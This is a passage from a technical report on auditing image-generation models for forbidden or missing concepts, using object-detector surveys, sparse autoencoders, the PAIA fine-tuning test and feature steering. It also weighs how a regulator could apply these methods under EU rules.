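Under the EU's regulation, whether that failure counts against the provider depends on whether the training is a "significant technical modification", a phrase that recital 12 doesn't define. "Significant" could refer to how much of the model changes, how much its output changes, or how much work the change takes.

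Measuring a modification's significance by output would leave the rule with almost no effect, since any modification that brought the forbidden pictures back would count as significant. Counting changed parameters also gives odd results. Training a small add-on on a hundred pictures changes none of the original parameters, while a teacher who retrains the whole model on watercolours changes all of them without intending to circumvent anything. Effort seems the most sensible measure because it fits the aim of stopping what is easy and foreseeable.

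However, the effort needed to restore a concept depends on who is doing it. One person may spend a week making an add-on that restores the concept, and everyone after that only has to download a small file. An examiner should record both levels of effort, and check whether such a file is already circulating before deciding which applies.

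## Mapping a model's concepts from the images it makes

Checking whether a file that restores a model's ability to depict cigarettes is in circulation only tests a concept the examiner has already thought of. To find out what else an image generation service depicts, or what it has stopped depicting since the last update, the examiner has to survey many concepts at once. Researchers have found ways to do this using only the images.

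### Counting everything a detector can name

Concept2Concept, the method Abdel Magid and colleagues used to count women in pictures of professions, uses a detector to label whatever it recognises in the generated images. The examiner gets a frequency, $P(c)$, for every label the detector used, including labels nobody expected.

The labels also show which concepts appear together. With $N$ prompts and $K$ images for each, the co-occurrence rate of concepts $c$ and $c'$ is

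$$P(c,c') = \frac{\text{number of images that contain both}}{N \times K}$$

Common concepts often share a picture by chance. A measure called lift allows for this by dividing $P(c,c')$ by $P(c)\,P(c')$. Suppose that out of 1,000 café pictures, 50 contain an ashtray, 40 a cigarette and 30 both. By chance, the two would appear together in about 2 pictures, so the lift is 15. An examiner who hadn't thought of cigarettes might notice the ashtrays first and find the cigarettes through them.

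Abdel Magid and colleagues also measure how much a concept depends on the prompt. They take the standard deviation of its frequency from prompt to prompt, $\sigma_c$, and divide it by the overall frequency:

$$CV(c) = \frac{\sigma_c}{P(c)}$$

The value is about 10 for system A, where one wording in a hundred always works, and 0 for system B, where every wording works 1% of the time. But with only ten images per wording, chance alone would give B a value of about 3, so measuring rare concepts this way requires many images per wording.

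In a small demonstration, Abdel Magid and colleagues prompted a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL for people of different ages jogging, sprinting or running. The detector found a woman in roughly 60% of the jogging pictures and a man in about 80% of the running pictures. When they prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a person with "a limb difference", the people usually wore shorts, and the detector repeatedly found sticks. These were branches, which may have been the model's version of crutches.

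Another case study tested a synthetic copy of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Its creator had prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the name of each class to make 100 pictures per class. The detector found dreadlocks together with beanies, masks and skis, which led the researchers to several classes with the wrong content. The model had drawn a band called Turnstile instead of a gate for "turnstile", and people instead of dogs for "redbone", a breed of hound. An examiner who counted gates would have found hardly any, but that doesn't show that the model can't draw one, because a prompt for a ticket barrier at a railway station might well have worked.

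The most serious finding was child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of prompts and generated images in which users had marked the image they preferred. Developers use a scoring model trained on it to rate and improve image generators. Abdel Magid and colleagues drew ten random samples of 1,000 entries each and kept the preferred images. Terms for children appeared together with sexual terms, which led the researchers to the illegal images. They also found sexualised pictures of adults generated from prompts that had not asked for anything sexual.

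The dataset's creators had screened it with a list of banned words, but such a list can't catch content that a model adds on its own, and this one also missed some explicit requests. They took the dataset offline after the researchers reported the entries. Examiners running a broad survey could likewise find illegal images that nobody requested, so it would be wise to decide beforehand whom to tell and how to store or destroy the files.

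### What the detector adds and leaves out

This kind of survey finds only concepts that the detector can label. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran five detectors on the same set of roughly 3,000 images and got noticeably different lists. Florence-2, which they used for most of their case studies, produced the most distinct labels. DETR, which is limited to a fixed list of everyday objects, was of little use. The researchers had no human labels to compare against, so they could measure how many different labels each detector produced but not how accurate those labels were. Detectors that draw boxes around objects also mostly cannot detect artistic style, because style is not an object in the image.

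The question given to the detector also affects the results. A replication of an earlier study on professions found women in 19.6% of images, compared with 31.6% in the original. The researchers think the difference is probably because many of the images contained no detectable person. They had their software answer "What is this person's gender?" for every image, and a model that has to answer this about an empty office may guess.

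The method works on closed services too. Abdel Magid and colleagues tried it on ten images from ChatGPT, which shows that the software runs, but ten images are too few to map the model's concepts. A concept that appears in a fifth of a service's images would be missing from about one in nine sets of ten.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes its own list

A sparse autoencoder learns visual concepts without anyone naming them, so it isn't limited to the detector's vocabulary. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) built one with 32,000 concepts and used it to compare generated images with real ones.

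Their pipeline starts with DINOv2, a vision network that learned to describe images without captions or labels. DINOv2 turns each picture into 261 vectors, most of them describing one small patch each. The individual numbers in a vector mean little to a person. The sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector $a$ as a combination of a few items from a dictionary:

$$a \approx \hat{a} = \sum_{k=1}^{32{,}000} z_k\, d_k$$

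Here $d_k$ is the $k$-th dictionary item, a vector of the same length as $a$, and $z_k$ is its activation, or how much of that item is used to represent the patch. Activations can't be negative, and all but the five largest are zero. A patch of garden wall might have an activation of 4.0 for one item, 1.5 for another and small values for three more.

During training, the autoencoder adjusts the dictionary and the rule that picks the activations to minimise the squared difference between $a$ and $\hat{a}$. The limit of five makes the items useful. If the network could use thousands of items for every patch, it could reconstruct the vectors perfectly without any single item corresponding to anything recognisable. With only five, it reconstructs them more accurately if one item covers brick and another covers ivy. Items tend to be recognisable in this way, but not always, so somebody still has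 to look at the images that activate an item most strongly and judge whether they share anything.

Bohacek and colleagues trained the dictionary on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. They used an archetypal autoencoder, which requires every dictionary item to be a weighted average of activations from real images. This is supposed to make the dictionary depend less on the random numbers at the start of training.

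The researchers had trouble naming the items. They showed GPT-4o a photograph of a ring on a wooden surface, with a heat map over the wood, and asked what concept the map marked. GPT-4o answered that it marked the ring, even after they explained the heat map in detail. It identified the wood only when they hid everything else. An examiner who automated the naming without checking the results could end up with a long list of wrong labels.

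The activations come from DINOv2 as it processes finished pictures, not from the image generator, so an examiner who can only prompt the generator can use this method.

### The score, and what it hides

To see what a model leaves out, Bohacek and colleagues took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and captions from the web. They gave the captions to four models that had learned from LAION-5B or datasets derived from it: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. Each real image $x$ thus had a generated counterpart $x'$ with the same caption. They then computed a score for each feature $k$:

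$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x)]\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $\xi_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in an image and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. If a feature is equally strong in both sets, the difference is 0 and $\delta$ is 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if $\delta$ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Solving $1/(1+e^{-u}) = 0.9$ gives $u = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, so the average activation has to rise by 2.2 for a concept to count as exaggerated, and fall by 2.2 to count as suppressed.

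(The paper also writes $\delta$ as a ratio of probabilities. With its definition of those probabilities, the ratio comes out the wrong way round and gives suppressed concepts high scores. The formula above is the one that fits the results.)

Because the score depends on the absolute difference, it can give odd verdicts, as these invented figures show.

| Average activation, real images | Average activation, generated images | δ | Classification |
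|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.92 | Exaggerated |
| 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.007 | Suppressed |
| 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | Neither |

In the second row, half of the concept's activation remains, and the score is close to its minimum. In the third row, the concept has vanished but doesn't count as suppressed. An examiner could catch such cases by reporting the ratio of the two averages next to $\delta$.

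Because activations can't fall below zero, the formula allows a feature to lose 2.2 only if it averages at least 2.2 in the real images. Bohacek and colleagues mention values of up to about 10. If 10 is the most a single image can score, a suppressed concept must appear in at least 22% of the real images. Yet their examples include bird feeders and DVDs, which surely don't appear in a fifth of the pictures on the web. The published scores therefore seem to involve some step that the formula leaves out, such as adding up activations over all the patches in an image or averaging only over images that contain the concept. The researchers have released their code, and a regulator would need to settle the point before relying on the thresholds.

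Rescaling is a smaller complication. Before applying $\sigma$, they rescaled the difference with a "temperature" of 0.8 for most of the plots and 0.4 for one. If they divided by the temperature, as is usual, the thresholds correspond to differences of about 1.8 and 0.9 respectively, instead of 2.2. Reports that a concept scored below 0.1 should therefore include the temperature.

### What the four models left out

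All four models had trouble with plain white areas on documents, even when the caption described them. Other gaps appeared only in particular models. For example, Kandinsky left out pans, which the others drew accurately. The exaggerated concepts included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Bohacek and colleagues looked for a concept that only one model exaggerated but found no clear example.

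Across the 32,000 scores, suppression was more extreme than exaggeration. Skewness, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and negative when the low end stretches further, was −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, −0.40 for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, and −0.23 for Kandinsky. It doesn't measure how many concepts were suppressed. Kandinsky's milder result may be partly due to its settings, since the researchers ran it at a guidance strength of 4.0 and the others at 7.5, and stronger guidance makes images less varied.

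The scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had a correlation of 0.82, which is unsurprising for two versions of the same model. The correlation between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other models was much lower, at 0.41 for PixArt and 0.46 for Kandinsky. Even those figures may be a little high, because the researchers compared every model with the same 10,000 real images. If that sample contained unusually many pans, pans would look suppressed in all four models. An examiner can't test one model and assume that another has the same gaps, even if both were trained on the same collection.

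Bohacek and colleagues counted how many of the real images activated each feature, and found that features for rare concepts differed more between real and generated images than features for common ones. That fits the experiments with coloured shapes, in which combinations became unreachable once a concept was scarce enough in the training data. But the count uses the sample of 10,000 images to represent billions of training images. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the formula, under which a rare concept should score near 0.5 because both averages are close to zero. The plot of this result used the temperature of 0.4, which makes differences look larger.

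They also tested the effect of preference training, which adjusts a model towards images that people like. For each caption, they measured the distance between the activations of the real and the generated image. The distances were smaller and more consistent for a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had gone through this training. Bohacek and colleagues call the technique safety fine-tuning, but a closer match to real images is worse for safety when those images contain something a regulator wants to keep out of the generated ones.

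A very close match can also be a sign of copying. The pairs with the smallest distances included repeated templates, such as the same garment outline, which the models had probably memorised. The largest distances came from a mixture of vague captions and real failures.

A model can depict individual concepts at normal rates but combine them in unusual ways. The researchers recorded which features were active together and found that generated images had about as many pairings as real ones, but often different ones. An examiner who checked only single features might miss a model that draws both children and cigarettes at a normal rate but puts them together far too often.

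The best evidence that low scores identify concepts a model can't draw comes from a follow-up test of two concepts. Bohacek and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 prompts for a bird feeder and 50 for a glossy DVD, generated five images for each prompt, and looked at all of them. Kandinsky generally failed to draw a complete bird feeder, though a string or a holder sometimes appeared, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw one. The results were reversed for the DVD. They report no success rates, and two concepts out of 32,000 are too few to show how often a low score corresponds to a real failure.

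### Could a regulator use the survey?

The method takes fairly little computing. Generating 10,000 images took about 20 hours per model on a single high-end graphics processor, and the whole project took about 200 hours. Finding reference images that resemble the training data is harder. Bohacek and colleagues had such a set because their four models were trained on a public collection, but an examiner of a closed service usually does not. The examiner can still compare the service's images with pictures from the web. However, a concept that looks suppressed may have been scarce in the company's data, or the company may have added a filter.

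The reference images also omit much of the content the law forbids. The original LAION-5B contained child abuse material, so the researchers used a later release from which the publishers had filtered unsafe content. Many of the original pictures had also gone offline. Because the images lack forbidden content and the captions seldom request it, the survey provides almost no evidence about whether a model could produce it, and a regulator could not fix this by adding the illegal images back.

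A low score shows that a concept is rare in images made from these captions, but it doesn't show that the model can't depict it. The researchers tried other wordings only for the bird feeder and the DVD, and they didn't steer the models towards missing concepts or train them on pictures of those concepts. A high score is more conclusive because anyone can look at the pictures. The survey can therefore refute, but not confirm, a company's claim that its model can't depict something.

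For rare concepts, even 10,000 captions are too few. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 images should appear 0.1 times on average in the sample, so there is about a 90% chance that the real images don't include it. If the generated images don't either, both averages are zero, $\delta$ is 0.5, and the concept looks normal. Bohacek and colleagues calculate how far sampling error could shift a score, but their printed formula gives a tighter bound than their proof supports. With the formula corrected and activations between 0 and 10, one feature's score should be within about 0.05 of its true value, at 95% confidence. For a concept that appears in neither set of images, this shows only that the true score is near 0.5, not whether the model can depict the concept.

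An examiner could expect ten examples of such a concept from a million captions, which would take about 2,000 hours of computing per model. Using only captions that mention the concept would take less computing, but the examiner would again be testing a concept that somebody has named.

DINOv2 also limits the dictionary. If DINOv2 gives nearly identical vectors for two people's faces, the examiner can't use any dictionary built on those vectors to tell which of them the generator drew. That could be a serious gap under the EU's ban on intimate images, which applies only if the person is identifiable. The dictionary learned its items from ImageNet, so a concept missing from ImageNet may have no item of its own.

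A familiar concept may be spread over several features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, 2026) compares features with concepts that people have labelled, and finds that matching groups of features to a concept works better than matching single features. The method then checks each match on pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, to see whether the matched features respond to the change. A regulator could use the same check before an inspection. If "cigarette" were spread over one feature for smoke, one for thin white objects and one for hands near mouths, a score for any one of them would be a poor measure of the concept.

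Refusals cause another problem on a commercial service. If the service returns no image for 300 of the 10,000 captions and the examiner drops those pairs, the survey leaves out the requests the safeguards stopped. Treating each refusal as a blank picture would lower the average for everything those captions asked for, including harmless objects in the background. It seems best to list the refused captions separately.

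The method may be more useful for comparing a service's output over time. An examiner could send it the same captions in January and June and compare the two sets of images, without reference images. If pans disappeared in between, the service may have changed a filter or updated the model. The examiner could then test pans specifically, as the researchers did with bird feeders.

### Newer models and other references

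The four models in the study date from 2022 and 2023, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the $\delta$ survey on a newer or closed model. Researchers have instead looked for methods that don't need the training data.

*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference images with text. For a prompt such as "a photo of a nurse", a language model writes $N$ variations that specify what the prompt leaves open, and the image model generates $N$ images from the original prompt. CLIP, a network that places texts and images in a common space, then gives each variation $i$ and image $j$ a similarity $S_{ij}$. For each variation, the method takes the similarity of the best-matching image, $\max_j S_{ij}$. If the lowest of these values are very low, the images miss some variations. A second measure detects images that match none of the texts. The final score averages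 the two measures and divides by the mean similarity, so that scores are comparable across prompts on different subjects.

Cohen and colleagues tested three models on nurses, and all three drew mostly women. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also made most of the pictures black and white, and FLUX.1 often added masks. To check the score, the researchers ranked professions by it and compared the ranking with American employment statistics. The rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.68 for an earlier method designed for social bias. Their method's correlation fell to 0.63 and 0.62 when they replaced CLIP with two similar networks. They also confirmed that stronger guidance makes the outputs more one-sided, so an examiner should keep that setting fixed where the service allows it.

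This makes the survey possible without any training data, but it measures the image model only against the variations the language model produces. If those never include a male nurse with a tattoo, the score can't show that such pictures are missing. For forbidden content, the language model may decline to write any variations.

Other recent work examines closed models on a smaller scale. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) compares real photographs of named concepts, such as glass and cloisters, with pictures from GPT-Image-1, Flux 1.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. An examiner can collect such photographs for any lawful concept without knowing the model's training data. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) includes three GPT-Image-2 pictures each for "marriage" and "freedom". Rings and hearts recurred in the marriage pictures, and open arms or released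 birds in the freedom pictures. Three pictures can reveal a pattern, but they can't show how strong it is or whether a differently worded prompt would avoid it.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Zheng and Fang (2026) try to identify concepts that appear in a set of images but not in the prompt. Their program, EmbGA, adds candidate words to the original prompt and uses CLIP to score how well the longer prompt fits the images. EmbGA then blends the vectors of high-scoring candidates, nudges some of them towards random words, and replaces each result with the nearest real word. It keeps a new candidate only if it scores higher than the older one it most resembles. The examiner doesn't have to guess the concept in advance and needs no access to the image model.

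Zheng and Fang tested EmbGA on six cases, with 500 Midjourney images for each. In one, they asked Midjourney for Einstein in a Parisian café wearing a top hat, then left the top hat out of the prompt they gave EmbGA. The experiment therefore tests whether a program can recover a missing detail from a closed model's pictures, not what Midjourney tends to add on its own. They report that EmbGA found better-fitting words than the six rival methods when each had a large search budget. They measured fit by CLIP score, so a person still has to compare the words with the pictures.

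All these methods depend on the concept appearing in the images at least occasionally. *RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for attributes that a model has learned but seldom draws, by training a sparse autoencoder on the image model's own activations instead of DINOv2's. It ranks the autoencoder's features by how rarely they are active and how much the matching pictures differ from the average. An examiner needs access to the weights to do this. The ranking covers only features that were active in at least some of the generated images, so it misses any concept that never appeared in the sample.

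## Looking for a concept inside the model

An examiner with access to the model's weights can look for a concept by measuring how the model processes a few real pictures of it. They then don't need to find a prompt that produces the concept or wait for it to turn up in generated pictures, and they may not need to generate any pictures.

This is particularly useful on sites where people share add-ons. Yuan and colleagues analysed the descriptions of 100,200 add-ons on Civitai, a large sharing site, and found that most uploaders gave no trigger words for the new concept, and that many of the triggers they did give were not English words. An examiner checking whether one of these files restores a forbidden concept could spend days guessing the trigger.

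### Testing a model with noisy pictures

Yuan and colleagues built PAIA (Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing) to find out whether fine-tuning has taught a model a particular concept. The examiner repeats a step from the model's training, adding noise to a reference image and measuring the error in the model's estimate of that noise. The examiner then does the same with the base model the uploader started from. If fine-tuning taught the concept, the fine-tuned model's error should be lower than the base model's. The comparison is necessary because some pictures, such as a clear sky, are easy for any model to denoise.

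The model still needs a prompt for this, and the examiner doesn't know the right one. PAIA gets round the problem because the prompt matters less late in denoising. The cross-attention scores that link a patch of the picture to the pieces of the prompt add up to 1. How far a small change in the prompt can shift a score $s$ depends on $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 when $s = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 when $s = 0.99$. Yuan and colleagues found that late in denoising nearly all the weight goes to a marker that opens every prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 that marker has the same vector whatever the user typed, so it carries no information about the request. (Their formal proof is weaker than their measurements. It shows that the prompt's effect has an upper limit, not that it fades.)

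Late steps are not the most informative ones, though. The model settles the structure of a picture early and refines textures later, so errors from the early steps distinguish concepts better. PAIA therefore uses the early steps as well, but puts back the base model's cross-attention parameters, because the prompt enters the network there. The result is the conditional calibrated error:

$$\mathcal{L}^t = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_{W'}-\epsilon_0\|^2-\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_{W}-\epsilon_0\|^2, & t\le\gamma \\[4pt] \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_{W''}-\epsilon_0\|^2-\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_{W}-\epsilon_0\|^2, & t>\gamma \end{cases}$$

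Here $\epsilon_0$ is the noise that the examiner added, and the other three $\epsilon$ terms are estimates of it by the base model ($W$), the fine-tuned model ($W'$) and the fine-tuned model with the base model's cross-attention ($W''$). The step counter $t$ runs down during generation, and Yuan and colleagues set $\gamma$ at the midpoint, so $t>\gamma$ covers the early half. They also divide the result by the base model's error, since errors vary in size between steps.

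Suppose an examiner suspects that a file called "harbour_light_v2" enables Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw the walrus from a supermarket's adverts. The figures below are invented.

| Reference images | Step | Base model's error | Error after fine-tuning | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The walrus | Early (t = 800) | 0.040 | 0.034 | −15% |
| The walrus | Late (t = 200) | 0.200 | 0.190 | −5% |
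| Other mascots | Early (t = 800) | 0.040 | 0.041 | +2.5% |
| Other mascots | Late (t = 200) | 0.200 | 0.202 | +1% |

The file makes the model better at denoising the walrus and slightly worse at denoising other mascots, as one would expect if someone had trained it on walrus pictures. Without the division, the late improvement (0.010) would look larger than the early one (0.006).

To decide what counts as a large enough change, PAIA computes the errors for a hundred or more unrelated images and trains an outlier detector on them. The detector, an Isolation Forest, cuts the data at random points and flags any example that only a few cuts separate from the rest. It would flag the walrus, but because it flags unusual values in either direction, it could also do so if fine-tuning had ruined the model's ability to draw walruses. An examiner should therefore check that the error went down.

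### How often PAIA is right

Yuan and colleagues report testing PAIA on 320 models that they fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 50 celebrities and 10 cartoon characters, though the groups they describe in the main text add up to only 240 models. PAIA was right in 92% of tests for both celebrities and cartoon characters. It found 94% of the celebrities that a model had learned and all of the cartoon characters. Its precision was 90% for celebrities and 86% for cartoon characters, which implies false positive rates of about 10% and 16% if the tests included as many absent concepts as present ones. Automated prompt searches followed by a classifier or CLIP reached at most 75% accuracy on celebrities and 77% on cartoon characters.

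They also tested popular community models from Civitai, which are add-ons. The first version of the paper had 690 of them, and the abstract of the revised version gives 771. The results by category cover the 690. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | Models | Concept present, PAIA found it | Concept absent, PAIA flagged it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
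| Celebrities | 174 | 162 | 9 | 94.0% |
| Cartoons | 145 | 140 | 4 | 96.9% |
| Video games | 192 | 187 | 11 | 95.8% |
| Films | 179 | 168 | 15 | 92.7% |

These are good results, but a false positive rate of about 5.7% (39 in 690) becomes a problem when searching a whole site. If 100 of 100,000 add-ons depicted a particular actress, PAIA would find about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 5,600 others, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be right. It would still rule out 94% of the site, and the examiner could check the flagged add-ons another way.

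PAIA's speed also depends on the job. Yuan and colleagues report that it is 18 to 40 times faster than existing methods. It takes about 54 seconds per celebrity when checking many concepts in one model, because it computes the errors for the unrelated images only once. Checking a single concept in a single model takes about 483 seconds, compared with roughly 930 to 2,000 for the prompt searches. Someone looking for one actress in 100,000 add-ons would have to start again with each model at this slower speed, which would take about 18 months on one machine.

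### What PAIA can't be used for

PAIA tests whether a model learned a concept from fine-tuning, which is a narrower question than whether the model can depict it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can probably draw a cigarette without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on a walrus would leave its error on cigarettes roughly unchanged, so PAIA would return a negative result for cigarettes even if the model draws them well. PAIA also needs a base model for comparison, which may not exist for a commercial model that the company trained from scratch.

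PAIA also needs reference images, and it works best on visually distinctive concepts. Many of its mistakes involved closely related concepts, such as two characters from *Star Wars*. It may make similar errors with a person's sister or lookalike, which could matter for a ban that depends on identifying that person. The tests covered celebrities, characters, and things from games and films. Yuan and colleagues excluded add-ons for styles and did not test acts, or models with several add-ons loaded at once.

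These tests also assume that the uploader isn't trying to hide anything. PAIA was 94% accurate on celebrities when an unrelated word triggered the concept. But an uploader who knew about the test could train the model specifically to pass it, and nobody knows how accurate PAIA would be then.

The great advantage of looking inside the model is that the examiner never generates the picture. This matters most when somebody has fine-tuned the model on illegal images, the case that Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026) address in *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*. They propose combining several checks that produce no suspect images, including inspecting the parameters and classifying the path that denoising takes, but they have not yet run controlled experiments on the combination. PAIA would also require illegal reference images, so in practice the examiner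 would have to be an organisation that may lawfully hold them, such as the police.

*Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) fine-tunes one copy of a model to learn the images in question and another to unlearn them, then measures how the output changes. The method doesn't need the original training data or the prompts. But it is designed to detect copying of particular works, so a negative result wouldn't show that a model is unable to depict something similar.

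### Features inside the image generator

PAIA gives a yes or no answer for one concept, but it doesn't show where the concept is in the network or whether that part of the network produces it. To find out, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the image generator's activations. This autoencoder describes what happens in the generator while it makes a picture, whereas Bohacek and colleagues' autoencoder described finished pictures through a separate vision network. An examiner can also change a feature partway through generation and see what picture results.

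Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, did this with SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that can make a picture in one to four steps. The prompt enters its denoising network through 11 blocks. They chose the four with the most influence on the picture and trained a separate autoencoder for each, on the change that the block makes to the activations:

$$\Delta D = D_{\text{out}} - D_{\text{in}}$$

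Each picture yields a 16 by 16 grid of these changes, so the researchers collected 384 million vectors per block from 1.5 million prompts. Their best autoencoders reconstruct each vector from up to 160 features in a dictionary of 5,120.

The choice of block matters because one block mostly affects objects and details, while another affects colour, material and style. A search for a painter's style in the block that handles objects might find nothing, even if the model readily produces images in that style.

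Researchers can also attach the autoencoder to the text encoder, as Concept Steerers does. According to *SAEmnesia* (2025), this works less well for removing concepts, because it doesn't act on what happens deeper in the model. A feature found in the text encoder is also poor evidence of what the model can depict, because the encoder may have learned "cigarette" from captions that the image network was never trained on.

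As with Bohacek and colleagues' dictionary, a person or a vision-language model usually has to describe what each feature responds to. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, skip the descriptions. For each feature they take the 64 image patches, all from different pictures, that activate it most. SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, turns each patch $P_j$ into a vector $E(P_j)$, and they average these vectors with the activations $a_j$ as weights:

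$$v = \nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_j\,\nu(E(P_j))\Big)$$

where $\nu$ rescales a vector to length 1. To find a feature for "red dress", they look for the $v$ closest to the vector for those words.

The search can return the wrong feature. In one example, a search for "red dress" returned a feature for dresses in general, since the word "dress" makes up half the query. Subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before searching fixed that. But the search always returns the closest feature, even if none is related to the query. An examiner who searched for "cigarette" would have to look at the 64 patches to find out whether the feature was relevant.

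### Switching features on and off

A name for a feature is only a hypothesis, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats it as one, to be tested by a controlled change to the network. Surkov and colleagues do this by adding the feature's vector $f$ to the activations in a chosen part of the picture:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,f$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the position in the grid. A positive $A_{ij}$ switches the feature on at that position, a negative one pushes it down, and zero leaves it alone.

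In an audit, the examiner could take prompts that don't mention smoking, such as a man waiting for a bus, and generate each picture twice from the same seed, with and without the suspected cigarette feature added. If cigarettes appear only with the feature, it probably helps to cause them. A third version should add a random vector of the same length as a control, as Shi and colleagues did. The examiner would then prompt for a man smoking and reduce the feature's activation. If the cigarettes stay, the model also has some other way of producing them.

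Guidance can hide the effect of adding a feature, because it amplifies only the difference between the run with the prompt and the run without it. Suppose that adding the feature shifts a noise estimate by $\delta$. If the examiner adds it in both runs, the difference between them stays the same, so the final estimate shifts by only $\delta$, and the examiner might wrongly conclude that the feature does nothing. Surkov and colleagues instead add the feature in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the other. If the shifts simply add up, the final estimate moves by $(2\lambda-1)\,\delta$, or $9\delta$ at a guidance strength of $\lambda = 5$.

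To measure such effects, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark from 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. They took the features most active on the pig, moved them into the generation of the bunny, and measured how closely the result resembled the target and how much the picture changed overall. They compared this method with moving individual neurons and with a simple form of steering that copies all the activations at once.

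Features did better than both in eight of the nine types of edit. The exception was deleting an object, because the object often moved to another part of the picture instead. An examiner who switches off a feature in one region should therefore check the whole image before concluding that the object is gone. Surkov and colleagues also call the simple steering "highly effective", and their results came closer to those of steering as they moved more features.

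A feature's effect can also depend on when it is active. Surkov and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a diffusion model settles the layout first, then the content, then materials and style. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to study how concepts develop over the denoising steps, and *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) presents autoencoders designed for the same problem. Switching on a layout feature only in the last few steps would probably change little, so a report of a negative result should state the steps at which the feature was active.

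Removing a concept is a practical way to test whether features cause what they seem to represent. *SAeUron* (2025) uses an autoencoder to suppress a concept's features while the model generates an image. It reports the best results on a standard removal benchmark, with 10% more computing time. These results would be hard to explain if the features only reflected the concept and did not help produce it. However, the method doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the autoencoder and get the concept back. For legal purposes, the method is therefore closer to a filter than to an inability to depict the concept.

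### Results on newer models

SDXL Turbo uses an older network design, while many newer models are diffusion transformers. Surkov and colleagues gave some examples of working features in one diffusion transformer, FLUX Schnell, but Xu and colleagues studied such models much more thoroughly. They trained 150 autoencoders on two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the type of autoencoder and how the data was prepared.

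An autoencoder could reconstruct the activations accurately and still have many dictionary items that it hardly used, or that responded to too few pictures to interpret. Researchers often report reconstruction accuracy as the main measure of an autoencoder's quality, but it is a poor guide to whether the dictionary has an item for the concept an examiner is auditing, such as cigarettes.

Xu and colleagues then tested features on 1,000 cases, covering 100 target concepts, such as colours, materials and patterns, in ten contexts each. The prompt left the attribute open in some contexts and specified a conflicting one in others. For each case they picked a single feature, added it to one region at every step, and measured how much closer the region came to the target description. The best configuration produced 86% of the gain of a comparison method that uses the full difference in activations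 between the original picture and one that already shows the target.

One feature out of thousands accounts for most of the effect, which is impressive. But the 86% is the highest result across configurations, and for each case Xu and colleagues tried several strengths and kept the best. They also used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to grade the result. If SigLIP 2 misclassifies burgundy as red, it can select a burgundy feature and then give the burgundy dress a high score. Human judges would be a useful check.

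Increasing the strength doesn't always help. In one example, doubling it brought the dress no closer to the target and nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture. At high enough strength, the results an examiner sees may reflect damage to the model rather than provide evidence about it.

### What a feature for X shows

Finding a feature for X does not show that the system will draw X, partly because a feature can respond to a concept without helping to produce it. A "cigarette" feature, for example, might respond to smoke or to hands near mouths, and switching it on might produce only fog. Xu and colleagues cite work on language models by Arad et al. (2025), who found they had to separate features' role in responding to a concept from their role in producing it. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), also about language models, describes earlier studies as showing that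 features can "sometimes" work as controls.

Even if activating the feature makes the model draw cigarettes, a user may be unable to activate it with a prompt. In Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' work on coloured shapes, steering produced some combinations about half the time, while prompts hardly ever did. Filters on the finished system may also block every cigarette the model draws. A feature that passes the causal test is evidence about $m$, how often the model depicts something, or at least about whether $m$ could be above zero. It is not evidence about $b$, the share that the safeguards block, so it cannot establish $r$, the rate at which users get the picture.

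Xu and colleagues collect the patches for each feature from pictures that the model generated. If those patches clearly show cigarettes, the examiner can prove with the pictures alone that the model has drawn cigarettes. The feature adds an explanation of how the model does it, and perhaps a way to find more examples. The feature would be much more valuable if the pictures were ambiguous, or if they showed only parts of the concept and switching on several features together produced the whole.

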